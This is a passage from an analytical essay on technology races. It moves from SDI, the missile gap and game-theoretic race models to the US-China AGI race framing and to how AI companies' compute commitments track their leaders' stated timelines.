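The American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, assembled a group to study these weapons. In April 1987, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues) estimated that an informed decision would need at least another decade of intensive research. That moved the decision, as well as the weapons, to 1997 or later.

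Chemical lasers had produced a little over 200 kilowatts and needed at least a hundred times as much power. Another type, the excimer laser, had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules, but a ground-based weapon would need 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much. The lasers would also need to survive attack and distinguish warheads from decoys. Bloembergen and colleagues thought nobody yet knew enough to say whether any of this was possible. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was more optimistic and challenged them on ten technical points in *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study* (1987).

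SDI officials had an alternative that could be ready sooner: kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it. The *Postscript* to the physicists' study describes a letter from George Pake, who headed the study's review committee. Pake noted that the SDI office had shifted its emphasis to kinetic weapons during the study. Lasers would now mainly help to identify decoys. The officials had responded to the distant date for lasers by choosing a different technology.

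The budget rose after the physicists' report, from about $3.2 billion in fiscal year 1987 to $3.6 billion in 1988 and more than $4 billion in 1992, although Congress usually gave less than the White House requested. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack of up to 200 warheads. A large cut came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1993, with about $30 billion spent, defence secretary Les Aspin declared the "Star Wars" era over and turned the programme towards shorter-range missiles because, he said, the threat had changed.

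### Why the Soviet Union stopped trying to match it

Soviet leaders also asked when the new weapons might arrive. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs their response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. Shortly after Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototype directed-energy weapons before about 2000.

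A distant date did not keep the Soviet Union out of a race in missile defence and space weapons. In July 1985 it approved two large research programmes to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a defence, without committing to build one. Podvig thinks the defence industry, which wrote the proposals, saw a chance to secure money for projects it already had. One of the programmes even included the Mir space station.

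Two years later the leadership largely reversed course. In 1985 it had ordered a mock-up of Skif, a spacecraft meant to carry an anti-satellite laser, for launch in 1986, although nobody had a suitable laser. Officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests before the mock-up flew in May 1987. It failed to reach orbit, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

Velikhov's forecast can't explain this reversal, because his commission had made it before either decision. Podvig gives two other reasons. The first is that after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Soviet leaders saw weapons tests in space as an obstacle to an arms agreement. The second is that they had a cheaper way to respond. In July 1987 the military and the defence industry presented plans for anti-satellite weapons and for missiles that could get through a defence. Some missiles would burn their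 fuel faster, leaving less time to shoot at them, and others would spin to spread a laser's heat. Most of the plans used proven technology.

The distant American date probably made the cheaper plan easier to accept. New Soviet missiles were due in the mid-1990s, several years before Velikhov's commission expected even prototype lasers, so designers could include the countermeasures in them if needed. Podvig writes that this assured the leadership that it could respond in time. The leadership never put the missile countermeasures into effect. On this evidence, Soviet planners found a way to avoid most of the race, though some people credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union into one it could not afford.

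### Two computing programmes

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. It cost about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. By 1992 its engineers had built fast machines for running programs based on formal logic, but none that could hold a conversation. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised machines. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

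The ministry did not cancel the project, which ran to the end of its planned term, so officials never had to decide whether the goal had become too distant to pay for. In 1992 the ministry also began another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, with more emphasis on neural networks. It seems to have lost faith in one method but stayed willing to wait another decade for results.

The Japanese plan had alarmed American officials, and in 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response. Its planners wanted $600 million for the first five years and promised a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In 1987 the vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at three kilometres an hour.

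Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, cut its AI research sharply. He thought DARPA should back technologies that were about to succeed, and he did not believe AI was one of them. His reasoning is close to the claim that people are less willing to race when the payoff seems distant, but he also thought little of AI researchers' methods, so we can't tell from his decision which doubt mattered more. DARPA kept funding fast parallel computers, which became part of a wider federal programme in high-performance computing. Strategic Computing had cost about $1 billion by the time it ended in 1993. Like SDI, it had changed its goal while keeping its name for a time. The Japanese project that had helped inspire it was also over by then.

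### Why missile defence kept going

American work on missile defence continued after 1993, although it was still nowhere near producing a shield against a large Soviet or Russian attack. In 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. The next year Congress made it national policy to deploy a defence against limited attacks as soon as technology allowed, and in 2004 the military placed the first interceptors for it in Alaska.

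Officials did cancel individual weapons. In 1996 the Air Force began developing the Airborne Laser, a chemical laser carried in a Boeing 747, and planned to shoot down a test missile in 2002. It first shot one down in 2010, and the Pentagon ended the project the following year, after spending about $5 billion. The main objection was the laser's limited power rather than the delay. Defence secretary Robert Gates had pointed out that it would need to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to work from a safe distance.

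In May 2025 President Trump revived something close to Reagan's goal with Golden Dome, a planned national shield that he promised to finish before his term ended in January 2029. The Pentagon puts its cost at $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office at $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). Its most ambitious part is a large fleet of interceptors in orbit, which do not exist yet but which companies are already competing to build (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the plan on technical and financial grounds.

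*Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that the programme had committed 90 percent of its funding by August 2026. Its commander warned that month that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the money a priority. In November, Senate appropriators cut deeply into a $17 billion request in a draft bill. They complained that the programme depended too much on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget laws (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, replied that work was continuing with money already committed (Minadeo, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). This dispute is about funding and began well before the promised date.

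Missile defence had powerful contractors and a lot of money already spent on it, but so did the nuclear aircraft, which Kennedy cancelled. The aircraft employed more than 7,000 contractor staff in several states at the time, and Idaho, where General Electric tested its engine, had secured a seat for one of its senators on the congressional committee for atomic energy. Kennedy wrote in his message that the national interest required the government to "cut our losses". Money already spent is also a weak reason to finish a missile shield that would cost at least another $100 billion, even on the Pentagon's estimate.

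Missile defence had two advantages that the aircraft lacked. One was that its supporters could point to a new threat when an old enemy became less threatening. They cited the Soviet Union in 1983, accidental or limited launches in 1991 and North Korea after 1998. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the current aim as stopping strikes on the national leadership and attacks by rogue states.

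It also produced useful weapons along the way. Interceptors that can stop a few short-range missiles are useful to an army even if a national shield never works, whereas a nuclear aircraft that could not fly was of no use to the Air Force. A programme with partial products has several payoff dates, and the last one can slip for decades while the earlier ones are met. AI companies that sell today's models while working towards AGI are in a similar position.

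### What these cases can't settle

These famous cases were chosen because historians already knew how they ended, which makes it easy to attribute cancellations to delays. Suppose that 80 out of 100 programmes fall behind schedule, and officials cancel 20 of the late programmes and 5 of those on time. Anyone who studied only the 25 cancelled programmes would find that 80 percent had been late and might blame the delays. Yet officials cancelled a quarter of each group, so lateness made no difference.

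The recorded reasons for a cancellation may also be misleading. A politician who cites a distant date avoids saying that the idea was bad or that someone else needed the money more. In 1959 the Pentagon refused to start a flight programme for the nuclear aircraft, mainly, it said, because the available technology could not produce a useful one. An assistant secretary of the Air Force told Congress that the budget had also played a substantial part. American law encourages officials to describe a programme's problems as cost problems. Since the 1980s, the Pentagon has had to justify continuing with a weapon if its unit cost rises enough, but a long delay alone has not triggered that requirement.

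Government decisions can also cause the payoff date to slip. When the government cut the nuclear aircraft's budget in 1953, it postponed ground and flight tests indefinitely. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission complained in 1959 that repeated changes of aim had "consistently extended the date" of a first flight. A programme that is losing political support will get less money, fall behind and perhaps be cancelled, and the delay may then look like the reason for the cancellation.

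News that a payoff date has slipped often comes with doubt about whether the goal is possible. Bloembergen and colleagues, for example, reported both a later date and doubts about feasibility for laser weapons. Either could lead an official to abandon a programme, and in the patent-race models an actor can lose confidence in a goal without changing its forecast of how long success would take. Separating the two effects would require officials' estimates of feasibility as well as their dates, and few programmes recorded them.

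A fair sample would include every programme above a certain cost that began in a given period, even the successful and forgotten ones. For each year, researchers would record the expected finish, the remaining cost, the belief in success, the state of any rival and the party in power, using only documents written at the time. They could then test whether officials were more likely to cancel a programme in the year after its date slipped than to cancel a similar one whose date had held. Delays caused by a factory fire or a strike would help most, because they reveal little about whether the goal is feasible. The Pentagon has sent Congress regular reports on the cost and schedule of major weapons since 1969, so much of the data exists for the United States.

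Existing studies answer only parts of this question. A 2011 review for the US Army counted 22 major programmes that the Army had ended before completion between 1990 and 2010, but the count has no comparison group. The economist Joshua Krieger came closer to a fair test in *Trials and Terminations* (2021), which compares how drug companies treated their own projects before and after a competitor abandoned a similar drug. When the competitor's drug was for the same disease and used the same technology, companies became more than twice as likely to drop theirs. A rival's exit leaves more of the market to the remaining companies, so they should have become keener to continue if only competition mattered. They seem to have quit because they learned that the approach might not work, which changed their beliefs about feasibility rather than about the payoff date.

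## What happens when an actor misjudges a rival's progress?

The drug companies in Krieger's study knew when a competitor had given up. Governments that race for secret weapons seldom have such clear information, so they have to guess how far a rival has come. If they overestimate its progress, they may race against a rival that never entered the race.

### How a false belief can come true

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a self-fulfilling belief, and an example shows how one could arise. Suppose two states both prefer that neither races. Each gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A state that believes its rival will race with probability q expects 3(1 − q) from holding back and 2 − q from racing, so it should race whenever q is above one half.

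If one state wrongly puts q at 60 percent, it starts a programme. The other state sees this and is now better off racing too, since racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth nothing. The first state's fear has come true, and its officials will probably take the rival's response as proof that they had been right.

Misperception can cause a race only with certain payoffs. If racing alone were worth 4, each state would race whatever it believed about the other, and better intelligence would change nothing. Blaming a race on misperception therefore means assuming that both sides would rather hold back together than win alone. This assumption is harder to make about an actor who expects victory to bring a decisive strategic advantage, unless the actor also fears the technology.

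### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps by 1959 if it hurried. They expected thousands later in the decade.

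A force of several hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to strike back. Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled that he and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

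In 1961, after American satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory, intelligence officers lowered their estimate of Soviet ICBMs. According to Ellsberg, they found four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev had been bluffing and had passed up the only years when a surprise missile attack might have worked. This made it hard to keep believing that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest.

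The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. At least 95 percent of that force therefore entered service after the government knew there was no missile gap. Some of those missiles must have been on order by then, but the government had time to cancel many of them. The mistake is therefore a better explanation for the start of the build-up than for its eventual size.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield and a colleague, compares the missile gap with the wartime fear of a German bomb. In both cases, brilliant people rushed to build a weapon because they thought a totalitarian enemy was ahead, and later regretted it. The physicist Leo Szilárd had kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years before he pressed for an American bomb, and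 Ellsberg had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy.

Belfield and his co-author accept that the physicists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. They are more critical of the missile build-up, because officials sidelined Army and Navy analysts who doubted there was a missile gap. They think better intelligence could have delayed the missiles. But building continued after 1961, which suggests that the intelligence would also have had to arrive before contractors and commanders came to depend on the programme.

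Telling a rival the truth may not help either. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it did. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans were cheating and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Is it safer to know where a rival stands?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are developing a dangerous military technology. Each state has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level. Only the winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster that would hit both states. If one state leads in performance by d, its chance of winning is

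1/(1 + e^(−md))

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 10. In *Racing to the precipice*, the model this one extends, the better performer always wins, which amounts to an infinite m.

As in Polborn's model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more. Suppose two equally capable states have full enmity, meaning that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If both are fully safe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9 when decisiveness, m, is 1, its chance of winning rises to only 52 percent and its payoff falls to 0.47. When m is 10, the same change raises its chance of winning to 73 percent and its payoff to 0.66. Because both states face this choice, they both stay fully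 safe in equilibrium when m is 2 or less. Above that, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, which is 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.2 when m is 10.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, making a race more decisive raises the risk or leaves it unchanged under most conditions. The exception is when the states know each other's capabilities. In that case, the risk climbs steeply at first but can dip slightly once m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 20.

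A state that learns its rival's position may become more or less careful, depending on how far apart the two are. The table shows the model's solutions for m = 10, again with full enmity.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 9% |

When states discover that one is far ahead, the race becomes much safer because the leader can be careful and still expect to win. The follower remains reckless but rarely gets to use the technology. Both states cut corners on safety when they discover that the race is close.

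If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state can't tell when its rival is close behind, so it stays fairly careful. A weak state suspects that it is losing and takes risks. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, this secrecy is safer than openness when m, which measures how much a performance lead improves the chance of winning, is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. States that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as those that know only their own, but few real states know so little about themselves.

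Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects. The United States learned from Sputnik that its rival was slightly ahead, and hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. During the missile gap, Khrushchev wanted the Americans to think they were too far behind to compete, but he offered no proof, and they responded like a weak state in the model that can't see its rival's position. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

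The model fits that case only loosely. It holds each state's resources fixed, so it can't produce a surge in spending. It also assumes that each state is uncertain but unbiased and knows the true range of capabilities its rival might have, whereas American analysts in 1958 overestimated the coming Soviet force by a factor of at least fifty. The model explains how uncertainty affects caution, but not how a whole government could make such a large error.

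In AI, the effect of openness about progress depends largely on how developers expect to reach AGI. If adding computing power to known methods is enough, a lead in chips might nearly settle the race, and rivals who learned that they were level would have strong reasons to cut corners. If AGI requires a new idea, luck matters more and openness is probably safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect states that foresee rapid progress to regard the race as more decisive. Expecting AGI sooner could therefore make racers less careful, even if they don't discount the future.

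The danger may be greater than these results suggest, because a losing AI developer could also cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state benefits less from its own caution. When states don't know their capabilities and enmity is 0.9, this lowers the safety they choose by up to 45 percent.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is an AI Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme would have multiyear contracts and top priority for supplies. All twelve commissioners approved the report. The recommendation gives no date by which either country might acquire AGI.

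The commission presented its evidence in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. State-led investment in its chip industry had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and its military was working on autonomous vehicles and AI for making decisions. This is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but not that it was trying to build AGI. The chapter also describes China's success so far as "mixed" and puts the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power.

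*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in the newsletter Obsolete the day the commission's report was released, points out that the report's nearly 800 pages mention AGI only where they recommend racing for it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The article also lists technical errors in the report, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and compares the episode to the missile gap. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It requires systems to be "as good as or better than" people and also superior to the sharpest minds at every task, so the people running a programme with that goal might not be able to tell when they had won.

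The commissioners had received classified briefings, so they may have known more than they published. The Tribune reported that in 2025 they put a recommendation about the race in AI and other advanced technologies into a classified annex. Outsiders can't judge evidence they haven't seen, but secret estimates had misled Ellsberg and his colleagues.

Some of China's behaviour may have been a reaction to American progress. The commission recounts that Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go in May 2017. Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", and the government published its AI plan two months later. That plan then alarmed Americans. The United States later restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which the commission acknowledges spurred China to spend more on its own chips. The commission then cited China's chip spending as evidence of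 the competition it wanted to win. But China had been investing heavily in chips for years before the 2022 controls, so the controls can't explain all of that spending.

Winning such a race might also prompt the rival to start racing. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern imagines that the United States reaches AGI first and shows it to the world. China, which had not been racing, then launches a crash programme and catches up within a year or two. Gwern asks what the United States would do with that year. Without a plan to use its lead, the United States would have provoked the rivalry it feared and gained only a head start.

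### How companies promoted the race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research into how technology companies used the idea of a race with China. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

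Other companies used the idea to win military contracts or to oppose regulation. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon gave his company a $249 million deal in 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals to the Trump administration for an AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

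These examples show what companies said and stood to gain, but not how much the companies changed policy, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Companies also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first, while the chipmaker Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world.

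The idea of a race has also outlasted the belief that AGI is near. Some of President Biden's advisers thought that AGI might be imminent and that whichever country built it first would dominate. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", yet the Trump administration still justified deregulation by saying the country was in a race. The administration defined winning mainly as getting the world to use American technology.

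Transformer has an interest here because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the think tanks and congressional fellowships that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy, which the article discloses. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. An account from a 2025 conference in Shanghai gives some sign of this. The American plan released that week opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

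### Preparing for a rival whose plans are unclear

A government can accept all these criticisms and still think it wise to prepare. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a useful tool and are not aiming for AGI. But intentions can change faster than a country can build data centres or train engineers. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission, reports that Chinese laboratories greatly narrowed the gap with American ones in 2025 despite the chip controls. It calls it "an open question" whether China chose to concentrate on spreading AI through its economy or did so because it lacked chips. If the shortage was the reason, China might start racing for AGI as soon as it had enough chips.

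Governments also underestimate their rivals. Germany and Japan did so during the Second World War. After the war, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Whether to launch a crash programme against a rival that may be secretly racing depends more on how the rival would respond than on what it is doing now. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is racing, that being caught unprepared would mean a loss of 50, and that the programme would prevent this loss but use resources worth 1. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 2.5, so the programme is worthwhile as insurance if it doesn't change the rival's behaviour. But if it raises the chance that the rival races to 50 percent, and a race between the two carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, the programme's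 expected loss is 1 + 5 = 6, and doing nothing is better.

Some preparations are unlikely to provoke a rival. Belfield and his co-author recommend gathering much better intelligence, though they warn that AI progress is easier to fake than progress in most military technologies. An AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would still be hard to hide completely, because leading researchers might stop publishing and the government would need to concentrate computing power. Transformer reports no concerted Chinese effort to concentrate it.

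The sooner a government expects AGI, the less time it has to wait for evidence about a rival's progress. Convincing evidence against the missile gap did not arrive until 1961, by which time analysts had expected the Soviet missiles to be in place. A government that expects AGI within two years may likewise have to decide whether to race before it can find out whether its rival is racing, while one that expects AGI in twenty years has time to check.

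## Do AI companies spend according to their stated timelines?

AI companies also have to order computing power before they know whether customers will pay for it, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. If shorter timelines make companies race harder, companies whose leaders state shorter timelines should commit more money relative to their revenue. A company should also spend more when its timeline shortens and less when it lengthens.

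### Comparing companies

Capital expenditure, the usual measure of such spending, covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, so it understates spending by companies that rent them. Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, or 3 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Yet by early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, as described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

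The table therefore gives capital expenditure for companies that mostly build their own data centres and long-term plans or commitments for the two that mostly rent. The 2026 plans for Google and Meta come from *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI's revenue comes from its audited accounts, as reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), and Anthropic's comes from the research firm Sacra. Most of the leaders' statements date from late 2025 or early 2026, when companies were setting their 2026 budgets, because beliefs formed later could not have influenced those budgets.

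| Company | What a leader said about timing | Spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, February 2026: about even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years | $895 billion of commitments by November 2026, some lasting 20 years | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, October 2025: goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | About $600 billion on computing by 2030, as planned in February 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
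| Google | Demis Hassabis, January 2026: 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade | Up to $185 billion in 2026 | $403 billion in 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, September 2025: superintelligence might be possible in three years | Up to $135 billion in 2026 | $201 billion in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, February 2025: no date, and companies that declare they have reached AGI are "benchmark hacking" | $72 billion from July to December 2025 | $159 billion in the same six months |
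| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, September 2025: AGI is certain, but no date | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years from 2025 | 996 billion yuan ($137 billion) in the year to March 2025 |

Some leaders were predicting more capable AI than others. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" means AI that is as capable as Nobel Prize winners and can do any job a person can do on a computer. An automated researcher might be less capable than that, and superintelligence would be more capable.

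The table appears to support the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI give near dates, and their commitments are many times their annual revenue. Sacra estimates that Anthropic had annualized revenue of $80 billion by the end of October 2026, so its commitments equaled about eleven years of revenue at that rate. Meta's plan equals 67 percent of its 2025 revenue, Google's 46 percent, and Alibaba's about 13 percent per year.

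But Anthropic and OpenAI are also young and growing very quickly, and any such company has to sign contracts based on the size it expects to reach. Among the established companies, Microsoft spent about the same share of its revenue as Google, although Nadella would not name a date. Six companies with such different finances are too few to show that a company's stated timeline affects its spending.

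OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare because neither has an older business to support it. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), so it spent at least $2.70 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent much less than OpenAI in total, but it was no more careful relative to its revenue, despite Amodei's reputation for caution.

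### Why Amodei did not buy more

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei to explain that caution. Patel argued that if a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away and would be worth trillions of dollars, Anthropic should want the largest data centres it could get. Amodei answered that the technology and the revenue would arrive at different times.

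He was 90 percent confident that the technology would arrive within ten years and had a hunch that it would take only one to three. He was less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow. It might take one or two years, or perhaps five, though he doubted it would take that long. AI might discover a cure quickly, but people would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. One programmer can start using new software in minutes, but a large company needs its lawyers and security staff to approve it first. Meanwhile, AI companies have to pay for data centres on schedule, even if the revenue comes late.

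Amodei then gave the example of Anthropic, which began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year after growing roughly tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit in advance to buying $1 trillion of computing per year, or $5 trillion over the five-year commitment he assumed. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company.

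Revenue growing tenfold a year would rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, so the company would be in serious trouble only if growth slowed sharply at that point.

His other examples are much stronger. If growth runs a year late, revenue at the end of 2027 is $100 billion a year instead of $1 trillion. Even if revenue then grows tenfold over the next twelve months, the company takes in only about $390 billion in that time. It owes $1 trillion for computing, so it is $610 billion short before paying its employees. If revenue grows fivefold instead, the company takes in about $620 billion and is $380 billion short. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which would not have covered either shortfall.

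Amodei accepted the risk of having too little computing to serve every customer. A company that buys too little loses sales and perhaps its lead, but buying too much could force it out of the race. A company can therefore expect AGI soon and badly want to get there first, yet still limit how much computing it buys.

Patel objected that if a competitor was spending $1 trillion a year, a company would gain a lot by matching it instead of spending $300 billion. Amodei thought the gain would be modest, because each further dollar spent on research buys less progress than the last. He also expects three or four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing. So although he expects powerful AI soon, he was not describing a winner-take-all contest. Someone who expected the first company to gain a decisive strategic advantage in 2028 would find it much harder to accept second place in order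 to keep their company's finances sound.

Patel objected that Anthropic was behaving like a company that expected trillions in revenue in about ten years. Amodei replied that he could hardly imagine the industry failing to reach trillions before 2030, and that the industry was already preparing for it. By his rough figures, companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and this would triple each year to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that comes to at least $1 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion in 2029. By those figures, the industry is spending roughly as his forecast implies, but no single company can count on getting enough of the revenue to support that much spending alone.

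Zuckerberg had used similar reasoning in September 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion. He said that if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history. He thought misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but a smaller risk. Meta earns about $200 billion a year, mostly from advertising, and could survive that loss, while in February 2026 Anthropic could not. The two men disagreed much more about the consequences of a mistake for their companies than about when the technology would arrive.

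### What Anthropic did next

Demand soon exceeded the computing capacity Anthropic had bought. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, they roughly tripled in three months. He blamed this growth for the company's difficulties with computing.

Anthropic then made several deals with SpaceX, owned by its rival Elon Musk, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, it also started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases and equips data centres that partners run. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract.

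These short-term purchases helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. But the third-quarter result also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without them Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. As Amodei had argued, buying too little was expensive but did not come close to threatening the company's survival.

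Anthropic's commitments seem to have grown greatly after the interview. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. Almazora put its computing bill at $518 billion in late September 2026, and five weeks later the amended prospectus gave $895.4 billion. These totals don't all count the same contracts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Forlini dates $417 billion of the deals to 31 December 2025, six weeks before Amodei spoke to Patel. If that is right, Anthropic had already committed to far more than his remarks suggested. But companies commonly close their annual accounts on 31 December, and the figure may cover contracts signed after that date.

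The growth in commitments does not show that Amodei had moved his date for powerful AI, because revenue growth could also explain it. Amodei had said that he looked at the revenue curve when buying data centres, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. On Sacra's figures, this was close to the tenfold growth that he had been unwilling to bet on fully.

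He may also have changed his view of how near powerful AI was. Anthropic warned in the amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Since revenue and signs of faster progress increased together, we can't tell from Anthropic's total spending which of them mattered more.

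The share of computing that a company gives to research would be more revealing. Amodei gave a simplified example of a company that buys $100 billion of computing a year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the spare computing goes to research. A company that overestimated its sales would therefore race harder without meaning to, until it ran short of money.

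Anthropic would also find it hard to spend less for several years if its timeline lengthened, though it could still spend more if its timeline shortened. Tully reports that 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts he examined can't be cancelled, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

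### Spending more while expecting AGI later

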